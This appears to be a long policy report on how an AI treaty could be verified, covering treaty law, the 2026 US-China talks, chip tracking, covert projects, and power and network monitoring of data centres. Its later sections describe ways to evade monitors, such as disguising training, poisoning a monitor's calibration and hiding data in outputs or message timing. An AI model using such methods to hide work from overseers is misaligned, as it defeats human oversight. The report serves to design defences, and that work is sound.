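A pause under the conditional treaty stops one model while its competitors continue, so the treaty is closer to pacing than to a hold. The treaty may be more useful after a hold ends, so states could use the two designs in sequence, with strict caps during the hold and audits afterwards.

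### What "binding" means

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It binds the states that have formally consented to it, usually by ratifying it after signature, but only once it has entered into force. A party must then carry out its obligations in good faith and cannot cite its domestic law as an excuse for failing to. Declarations, codes of conduct and voluntary standards do not create such duties, though they can influence governments and prepare the way for a treaty.

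A binding treaty may still require very little of states. Scholefield and colleagues describe framework conventions, in which states first agree on general aims and leave specific duties to later protocols. The UN climate convention is the best-known example. An AI treaty of this kind could be binding for years before it limited any training runs. There is also no international police force to enforce treaties. If a party violates a treaty, the others can suspend it or take measures against the violator, but a court can usually hear the case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

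Treaties bind states, while companies own most of the chips and do most of the training. Each party would therefore need domestic laws that made the treaty's limits apply to companies. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, and many treaty promises have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law. Congress would have to do at least the following:

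- prohibit training above the caps
- make owners declare their chips
- let foreign inspectors into private buildings
- give an agency the power to punish violations.

Research limits would also raise a constitutional question. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. They might have in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the principles of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

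States would have to prepare these laws early. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. With a similar delay, a state would miss the draft's 120-day deadline for listing chips and bringing them into declared sites.

### Diplomacy in 2026

None of the main diplomatic initiatives of autumn 2026 is known to have produced a limit on training, chips or research. They are closer to the preparatory steps that Scher and colleagues describe. In their account, the United States and China might begin by renouncing certain uses of AI and then set up secure channels between officials. The two countries would give each other confidential information about their most important systems and advance notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after taking these steps.

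In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the one-page Chinese statement contained little detail. A channel could help if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other, since a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But the channel would not let either government check what the other says, and neither is known to have promised advance notice of training runs.

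The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Scher and colleagues define superintelligence more narrowly, as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The difference could cause confusion in a treaty, because if the word covers all AI, it can't mark where a prohibition begins.

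Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would restrict one use of AI, but a state could keep the promise while training models of any size. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and "minimum guardrails" could mean anything from a shared list of forbidden uses to a limit on training, so the report is weak evidence of any particular obligation.

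Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls. The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the meeting. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would have to resolve these disputes, because it would normally allow parties to sell AI chips to one another under monitoring. The United States would have to give up much of its present policy towards China in return for having inspectors in Chinese data centres.

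The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, has more signatories, but the two most important states did not sign it. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. Outside testing resembles the audits in the conditional treaty, but "where appropriate" leaves the signatories plenty of discretion, and they set no common risk limit that could trigger a pause.

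In a speech on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent oversight could eventually mean something like the draft's technical body. For now, the call creates no obligations.

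Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is also still only a plan. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Disclosure and independent checks would be a useful start on verification, but the announced topics do not include a cap on training or control of chips. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). If the compact included binding limits, Britain would still need a law to impose them on companies.

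## Finding AI chips and detecting secret projects

A government that wanted to break Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would try to keep some of its AI chips off the inspectors' list by diverting new chips or not declaring old ones.

Inspectors could look for AI chips or for the data centres that house them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend doing both but expect tracking chips to be more reliable, because few factories make them, whereas secret data centres may be hard to detect. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites, so a violator might not need a large data centre.

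### Counting chips at the factory

New chips are the easier part. Astral Codex Ten points out that only a few companies design AI chips, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few manufacturers can produce them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The American and Chinese governments could tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and could send inspectors to each other's factories to make sure they did.

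The inspectors would count the silicon wafers going into a factory and the working chips coming out. A wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, and some are always defective, so a dishonest factory could report good chips as defective. Suppose it processes 100,000 wafers a year and 80% of its chips work, but it reports only 75%. It would have 300,000 unreported working chips. To prevent this, inspectors could test the rejects and watch the factory destroy them. They could also compare the number of chips with the amount of specialised memory that other factories had supplied for them.

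Counting chips at factories misses those made before the inspectors arrived and those made in secret factories. Advanced factories are much harder to hide than chips because they need rare and very complicated machines, but a state might manage to build one secretly during a halt that lasted decades.

### Registering sales and moves

After a chip leaves the factory, a register would list its serial number, owner and location. Inspectors would visit each declared site, check the chips against the register and install cameras to keep anyone from removing chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

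Chips could also report their own location. Several servers in known places would send signals to a chip and time its replies. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within five milliseconds can be at most 750 kilometres away. This would reveal only the chip's general location, and no foreigner would have to enter the building. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Existing chips would need a second processor to do this.

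Even an accurate register misses chips that nobody entered. Owners could also report working chips as broken, so inspectors would need to see the remains. A sale may look legitimate even when the buyer is secretly acting for someone else.

### What smuggling shows

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but buyers have found ways round the rules. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the American research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. It covers purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that American officials were already examining. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for H100s, $4.6 billion would buy about 147,000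 of them. The company did not necessarily supply that many chips to China, but the $4.6 billion gives an idea of how much business one intermediary can handle.

A model's weights can also provide evidence of which chips trained it. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, examined weights released by Chinese companies. Training starts from random initial values, which leave traces in the finished model. Different chips generate these values slightly differently, so the traces can be matched to the hardware that reproduces them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia chips that the United States restricts. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

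For two of the six models, the investigators confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips. This is good evidence about where the weights were first created, but the rest of the training may have run on other chips. A match also does not show how a company got access to the chips, which it might have rented abroad. The method could help inspectors check published models, but a covert project would have no reason to publish its weights.

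Smuggling under export controls doesn't show that a treaty would fail. American officials are now trying to keep chips out of China, whose government wants them. Under a treaty, both governments would have promised to help track chips, and Chinese companies could buy them legally if they accepted monitoring. But the smuggling routes would still exist, and a government planning a covert project could use them. Sales records may list some chips already in China as belonging to companies elsewhere, which would make the existing stock harder to find.

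### Finding the chips that already exist

Sales records are still the natural place to start. Astral Codex Ten explains that most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and that investigators could trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. These records show who first bought a chip, and investigators could then ask the buyer to produce it or prove they had sold it. This doesn't work if the buyer was a shell company that no longer exists.

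Scher and colleagues would combine these records with several other kinds of evidence, including electricity use. An H100 and its share of the server draw roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so 500,000 of them would need about 650 megawatts, before cooling. A new site using that much power would be conspicuous. But if a government divided the chips among a hundred sites, each would need only 6.5 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory. It could also put a site inside a steelworks that already used far more power, or generate the electricity on site. And a government that controls the electricity companies can falsify their figures.

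Satellite images can reveal new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses such images to study a large site in Inner Mongolia. The images showed that villages had been demolished to make way for data centres. Cottier and Bye estimated that the site could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computers and had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

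Outside observers could learn a lot about the Horinger site, but nobody was hiding it. Cottier and Bye also relied on Huawei's own documents to conclude that much of it was for AI. Satellite images can't show what is running inside a building, and a data centre underground or in an old factory would leave far fewer signs.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit officials and track purchases of cooling equipment. Their record on secret weapons is mixed. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites during the 1980s, but the full extent of its secret weapons programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British intelligence reported weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

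Whistleblowers can reveal what outsiders can't see. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of violation. A large AI project needs researchers, engineers and people to install the machines, and any of them might talk. But even a very large project can stay secret. The Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat breached a treaty and employed tens of thousands of people, yet it stayed largely hidden from the mid-1970s until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected in 1989. A covert AI project might need far fewer people, especially if AI did much of the research.

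A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that another party finds suspicious. It can settle a suspicion based on satellite images or informants' reports, but it can't uncover a site that nobody suspects. Governments may also be reluctant to request one. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to demand such inspections since 1997, and none is known to have used it. Delay is another problem, because a state could move its servers by lorry before inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors can find specks of uranium long after a state has removed the material, but chips leave no such residue. Inspectors who arrived too late might find only empty racks, cooling pipes and an unusually large power connection.

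Most of these methods are available now, but the more advanced tools that would let inspectors check what known chips are doing are not yet available. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a LessWrong writer who says they are not an expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on methods such as inspectors and satellites. A shutdown would at least make electricity use easier to interpret, because a data centre that is supposed to be off should not be drawing hundreds of megawatts.

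### Why the number of hidden chips matters more than their share

It would be simpler to track only new chips and let the old ones become a negligible part of the total. If the world's stock doubled every year, chips made before tracking began would account for half of it after one year and only 3% after five.

But the old chips that had not worn out could each do as much arithmetic as before. The limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues are absolute numbers, not shares of the world's computing power, so old chips matter as much as new ones. In the *AI 2040: Plan A* scenario, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. Just 0.1% of that is 200,000 H100s, which could reach the draft's training cap in about an hour and a half at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

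Chip wear would somewhat limit secret projects. In a discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, one reader argued that most AI chips probably break after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a covert project that couldn't replace them. But a careful violator could keep spares or smuggle in more.

A covert project's share of the world's computing power matters more when legal AI keeps improving. One of the scenario's co-authors argued in the same discussion that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have far more computing power. If the rest of the world had dismantled its chips, the same project might gain a great deal. The reader replied that Plan A has its own danger, because a secret AI smarter than the legal ones could help its owners take over some of the enormous legal data centres and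 robot factories. A small covert share therefore offers some reassurance to a government worried about falling behind a rival, but much less to one worried that a single hidden project could build something uncontrollable.

### Plan A's estimates of a covert project

Astral Codex Ten reports that under Plan A the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If the world had computing power equal to 200 million H100s, the remaining 1.5% would equal 3 million. The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects gives an 80% chance that China could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal, or between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100s on the same assumption. The 1.5% left untracked is therefore close to the pessimistic end of that range.

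The range depends on several assumptions:

- The United States carries out Plan A's policies competently.
- China is equally competent at diverting chips.
- China begins one year before the deal.
- The United States does not obtain unambiguous evidence of a violation.

The assumption about timing may be too favourable. A government that saw an agreement coming could begin earlier, and smugglers have already moved some chips out of sight. But the estimate also assumes that China wants to cheat and does it well, while a government that was truly afraid of superintelligence might not try. The last assumption leaves room for a lot of suspicion without proof, so the United States might have seen enough to ask for inspections.

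The supplement's median estimate was 1.5 million H100s, before accounting for the chance that the project is discovered. The scenario's story about a covert Chinese project uses a figure of about 500,000. One reader worked out that this project seemed to reach superintelligence only around 2044, although the pause began in 2030 and an open race would have reached it in 2031. The reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work.

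The reply was that a covert project would have far less computing power. The AI Futures Project assumes that about half of the world's 200 million H100s would be used for AI research and development. A covert project with 500,000 H100s would have one two-hundredth as many, so a calculation that took all the legal researchers' chips one week would take it nearly four years. With 2.8 million H100s, it would take about eight months. AI progress isn't simply proportional to computing power, but the comparison shows that the forecast depends heavily on the number of hidden chips.

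Better methods could also speed up a covert project, whose researchers could read about them because all AI research is public under Plan A. The AI Futures Project therefore wants legal AI to improve mainly through more computing power, since a covert project can't copy someone else's chips. This works only if regulators can slow research into better methods, and several readers doubted that they could.

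Astral Codex Ten says that a project using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish its main work by 2040. A covert project's chance of success then depends mostly on whether it can stay hidden for more than a decade.

The AI Futures Project thinks other governments would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100s. By 2040, it expects to be very confident that no such project exists, because of new technology such as reliable lie detectors. But in the discussion, a co-author put the chance of getting such lie detectors in a scenario like this at only about two in three. Larsen (2026), another co-author, acknowledges in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. The team's figures help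 show which assumptions matter, but they are weak evidence about how a real project would fare.

### The chance of catching a hidden site

Several weak methods of detection can be strong together. Suppose that each year satellites and power data have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden site, whistleblowers have a 20% chance and foreign intelligence agencies have a 40% chance. These numbers are invented for illustration. If the three methods are independent, the chance that all of them miss the site in one year is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 34%. The chance that they all keep missing it falls to about 11% over two years and less than half a percent over five.

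The failures of real detection methods are correlated. A government that hides a site well from satellites probably also screens its staff, guards its communications and keeps purchases off the books. The Soviet authorities had most of these advantages with Biopreparat. A spy among the inspectors could defeat several methods at once by telling the violator what the inspectors were looking for.

Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the site is so well hidden that none of the three methods will ever find it. For the methods to have the same average chances of success in the first year as before, their yearly chances in the other cases must rise to 40%, 27% and 53%.

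| Years in operation | Chance of staying hidden if methods are independent | Chance of staying hidden if all may fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 40% |
| 2 | 11% | 28% |
| 3 | 4% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 25% |

The difference is small in the first year but very large after ten years. A project that needed a decade would almost certainly fail if the detection methods were independent, but if they can all miss the same sites, more time doesn't help once they have found the sites they can find. The reader who expected chips to wear out estimated that, in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, spies would have an over 70% chance of uncovering a covert project. That is a personal guess, but it is much closer to the last column than to the one before it.

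Adding another method that fails for the same reasons would barely reduce the 25% chance that a secret site stays hidden. Random inspections might do more, because they don't depend on anyone having a suspicion. Suppose inspectors visited a random 5% of all buildings with a large power supply each year, and always recognised a data centre when they saw one. Even a perfectly concealed site would then have a 40% chance of being visited within ten years, and the overall chance of a site staying hidden would fall from 25% to about 15%. Dividing the project among many small buildings would make each one harder to notice from above, but would give inspectors more chances to find one. Inspectors would also have to choose from many more buildings, most of them belonging to ordinary businesses unrelated to AI.

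## Checking what known chips are used for

A state could also use chips that inspectors have already counted to break an agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets data centres keep running existing models, but chips that run those models by day could train a forbidden model at night. Data centre operators therefore have to show that their chips are used only for the work they have declared.

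Giving a rival's inspectors full access to its computers would also expose the operator's secrets, including model weights, customers' conversations and perhaps military work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe this conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some agreements. They conclude that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort.

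Harack and colleagues group the methods by where the evidence comes from. States can gather some evidence alone, through satellites and spies, but this rarely shows what a computer is calculating. Other evidence comes from mechanisms inside AI chips, equipment elsewhere in the data centre, and people. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper for the Safe AI Forum by American, Chinese and other authors, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspectors fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic proofs under proof, and meters and network devices under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues regard the three approaches as complementary and note that some methods are more mature than others.

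### Re-running a random sample

The most direct check is to repeat some of the declared work on a trusted computer and compare the results. The operator keeps a log of everything its chips do. For each entry, the inspectors receive a hash, a short code calculated from the data. Changing one character of the data changes the hash completely, but nobody can work out the data from the hash. The hashes therefore give the inspectors a record that the operator can't rewrite later, without revealing any secrets to them.

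They then choose entries at random. For each one, the operator sends the model, the user's question and the original answer to the trusted computer, which checks them against the hashes and runs the model again. The computer outputs only whether the new answer matches the original and whether the agreement allowed the work.

Suppose that 1% of the work segments in the log are forbidden and inspectors re-run 300 segments. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on permitted work, so the chance that all 300 do is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden segment, whatever the size of the data centre. They need more checks to find a smaller share of forbidden work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding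 misreporting of 0.1%.

But at a site with 100,000 H100s, 1% of the computing is the work of 1,000 chips, which could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. If the inspectors re-ran 300 segments a day, they would check 3,600 in that time, and about 36 of those would be forbidden. The operator would gain nothing by training more slowly, because a run of a given size takes the same number of segments at any speed. The table assumes 300 checks a day at a fully used site of this size, with segments of equal length.

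| Size of forbidden run | Share of one day's computing | Forbidden segments checked, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 0.12% | 0.35 | 30% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 1.2% | 3.5 | 97% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 12% | 35 | Almost 100% |

### Cheating on the declaration

These odds apply only to work that appears in the log, so an operator that wanted to cheat would start by falsifying the log. It could leave out the forbidden job and account for the missing time by claiming that permitted work took longer than it did. It could also list the job but misdescribe its purpose. Inspectors who reran the job would then get the same result, and they would have to judge from the code and data whether the agreement allowed the job.

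Cankaya and colleagues propose looking for undeclared work by monitoring the data that leaves a data centre, since a secretly trained model is of little use until its weights or the results of its work get out. Their device would sit on the cables between the data centre and the outside world and hash everything that passed through them. The operator would have to keep the original data and explain any traffic the inspectors asked about, so it could not easily send out weights disguised as answers to users. The device would also overwrite the parts of network messages where a sender could hide data, and change the timing of messages, since a sender could also encode data in the pauses between them.

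Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter would copy the light signal that carries hashes to the inspectors, and the operator could check this copy to confirm that no other data was leaving.

The device could not stop the hidden work itself. Someone could still carry the weights out on a disk, so the building would need guards and cameras. A cheating operator might also hide data in genuine answers. Language models generate words partly at random, and the operator could control those choices to encode a message. If the operator had to record the random numbers it used, inspectors who re-ran the work would expose most such tricks, provided they could repeat the calculation exactly.

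### Why training is harder to repeat

Answering a user takes a few chips a few seconds. But *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post about Cankaya's proposal, points out that repeating even a short stretch of training could occupy the whole data centre, because thousands of chips exchange results after every step.

Training is also difficult to repeat exactly. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and fast training systems don't always use the same order. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for auditing training, therefore compares the updates to the weights and allows for harmless numerical differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hashes to show that nobody has altered the records, and accepts a repeated calculation if it falls within a set tolerance. Allowing for small differences prevents false accusations,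 but it also lets a cheat make small changes.

The LessWrong post speculates that distributed training might make it easier to check what chips are used for, because inspectors could re-run the work of one group of chips if separate groups work alone for many steps between exchanges.

The difficulty matters most when a hold ends, because inspectors then have to check both running models and permitted training. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) notes that *AI 2040* recommends starting with checks on running models, which are probably easier. Lui warns against putting nearly all the effort into those checks.

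### Reading power and network traffic

Inspectors can also learn what kind of work a chip is doing from its power use, without seeing any of its data. Each update to the weights during training causes a brief dip in power use that doesn't occur when a finished model answers users.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, distinguished between training a model, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training examples.

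Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways, which reduced its speed by 28% to 69%. Their improved classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, although it had no examples of the disguise it was facing. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed ordinary use of the model with brief updates to a small set of added weights. The classifier caught only 48–88% of this training, depending on the model, but at least 98% after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the dip in power.

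Nvidia chips also have built-in counters for power, temperature and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) use nine of these counters, which add no overhead. Their method's average accuracy is about 98%, but it detected only 43% of training disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. A more basic problem is that the operator's own software reads the counters, so the operator could show inspectors a recording from a day when the chips were doing permitted work. Inspectors can avoid this problem by using their own sensor.

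A classifier may still miss a disguise that nobody foresaw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore recorded only permitted work and built a monitor that raised an alarm at anything different. On one H200 chip, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate in a busy data centre is uncertain.

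Kimpson also found a way to make the monitor miss hidden training. He added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed every stretch of one kind of hidden training, while raising fewer false alarms than before. Running some undisguised training as a test did not reveal the fault, because the monitor still caught over 99% of it. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording of permitted work and test the monitor with well-disguised training. Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, and his disguises did not adapt to the monitor, whereas a government's probably would.

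Metering a building's power would be easier than putting a sensor on every chip. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, usually about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated recordings in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, they detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step and hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. A full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs, and small experiments suggested that the disguise would require 93–267% more computing to get the same result. Power data from a real data centre may be less clear, and the method would also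 flag other work with a similar rhythm as training.

Power readings are much weaker evidence of how much computing took place, because the energy each operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster number format.

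The strictest additional conditions, including re-running the declared work, reduced the figure to 5.9%. But if the same share applied at a site with 100,000 H100s, that 5.9% could still reach the treaty's training cap in about two days.

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by restricting network traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. A group writing 100,000 word fragments a second would send less than a megabyte of text a second, but a full set of updates for a model with 100 billion weights is about 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send at a megabyte a second. Inspectors would need to check the equipment and cables but not any code.

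Training methods that exchange updates less often would weaken this restriction. A group of 128 H100s could also reach the training cap by itself in about three months, so inspectors would need smaller groups or additional checks.

### Mechanisms built into chips

Some leading AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing. The chip runs a program in a protected area that the chip's owner can't read or alter, and signs a statement identifying the program. Inspectors can then check that the program is on an approved list without seeing the data it used.

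But they would have to trust the chip's maker. The Chinese government might suspect a hidden back door in an Nvidia chip, and the American government might suspect one in a Huawei chip. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

A separate secure processor could sit beside each AI chip. It could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tried to tamper with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues expect entirely new mechanisms inside chips to take several years to reach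 a meaningful share of the world's AI computing. They think separate equipment might be ready after several months of focused work.

Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to trust the hardware. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and several universities, describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. But a proof covers only the answer that comes with it, so inspectors would still need another way to check whether the operator's chips were also doing other work.

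### Inspectors and a jointly trusted data centre

Inspectors on site can begin work before any of this technology is ready. They can compare the cables with the plans, seal unused connections, interview staff and read code if the operator allows it. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for missing technology. But an inspector can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it, and might miss something, take a bribe or steal secrets. Harack and colleagues see checks that rely on people as quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

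Arms control has dealt with a similar conflict between inspection and secrecy. For about two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. This let them check what came out without learning how the factory worked. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

Some checks require looking at secret data, and Harack and colleagues propose doing these in a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together. The operator would supply its model, code and training data, with hashes to prove that it had really used them. The inspectors would supply tests, kept secret so that the operator could not prepare for them. The computers would run the tests and release only the results.

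The operator might worry that a test was designed to steal its secrets. Ten thousand yes-or-no verdicts a day could carry at most about 1.25 kilobytes. At that rate, copying a large model would take hundreds of thousands of years, but a day's verdicts could contain a short description of a new training method. The operator would therefore want to review the tests, or at least limit the number of verdicts.

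Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The LessWrong post on Cankaya's proposal describes an alternative that needs no jointly trusted chip. Each side would put its own computer in a sealed room at the operator's data centre, and the computers would communicate only through light signals. Both computers would repeat the calculation, and the operator would check everything the inspectors' machine sent out. If the results differed, a neutral computer or a team of people could examine the discrepancy.

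### What companies could do first

Companies could start with less complete checks before states reach an agreement. The AI Futures Project's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and outside customers. Independent auditors would check that the computers they could see were doing the reported work and that the company had no other computers.

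The reports would be useful even for rules that don't mention computing power. For example, if a company must wait before using a new model in its own research, auditors have to know that none of its internal computers are running the model. They also have to check that the company isn't getting the same help from the version it sells to customers or from another company's model.

Lifland argues that the reports would also help regulators slow research into better methods. If regulators delayed only training runs, researchers could keep finding improvements and use them all in the next run, causing a sudden jump in capability. China might also steal the unused improvements. Lifland would therefore prefer to limit the computing power used for AI research. But the categories would be hard to audit, because an experiment can improve both safety and capability, and companies would want to count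 as much as possible as safety research.

Outside evaluators could give auditors more context if they had the employee-like access that Amodei proposes. Groups such as METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, would check whether a company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying promises about pacing, and compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

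Embedded evaluators could notice a misleading category or an unexplained project that would not show up in a power reading. But they might come to depend on the company's goodwill, and a rival government would have little reason to trust evaluators the company had chosen. A treaty would probably need international evaluators or technical evidence that both governments could check.

### What engineers have built by late 2026

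The current-sensor experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson are among the most developed tests on real hardware, though each used only one chip. Both used equipment hosted by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is also building a pilot system for re-running work, with network taps on a rack of H200s. Its engineers are also working on related problems, such as proving that a computer's memory has been wiped.

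The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the verification methods there, and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo's account gives no detection rates for either project.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes an implemented system that uses random checks to verify whether training followed rules for protecting personal data. A secure processor repeats a small, random selection of training steps, without revealing the selection to the main chips in advance, and stops the run if the results differ too much. An agreement on AI could use the same principle, but the inspectors would need a secure processor that both governments trusted.

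Cankaya and colleagues have designed their network device but not yet built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A working inspection system would take much more, because a large data centre has many outside connections and the equipment would have to handle millions of messages a second while a government tried to defeat it.

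## How reliable verification must be before scaling resumes

No inspection system catches every violation, so governments need a standard short of perfection that still protects them. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, gave one in 1988, when the US Senate was considering a treaty to abolish medium-range missiles. He thought verification was good enough if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator the benefit of it.

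For AI, the time to detect a violation plus the time to respond must be shorter than the breakout time, which is how long a state needs to get from its first act of cheating to a dangerous capability. Suppose the breakout time is 12 months. If other governments take five months to discover the project and four to stop it, they have three months to spare. If they take eight months to stop it, they are a month too late, even though they discovered it just as quickly.

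Detection time is also a matter of chance. In the earlier example with satellites, whistleblowers and spies, the three methods together had a 66% chance of exposing a hidden site within a year if they worked independently. At the same rate, their chance of exposing it within three months is 24%. The parties would therefore have to agree on a probability of detection as well as a deadline.

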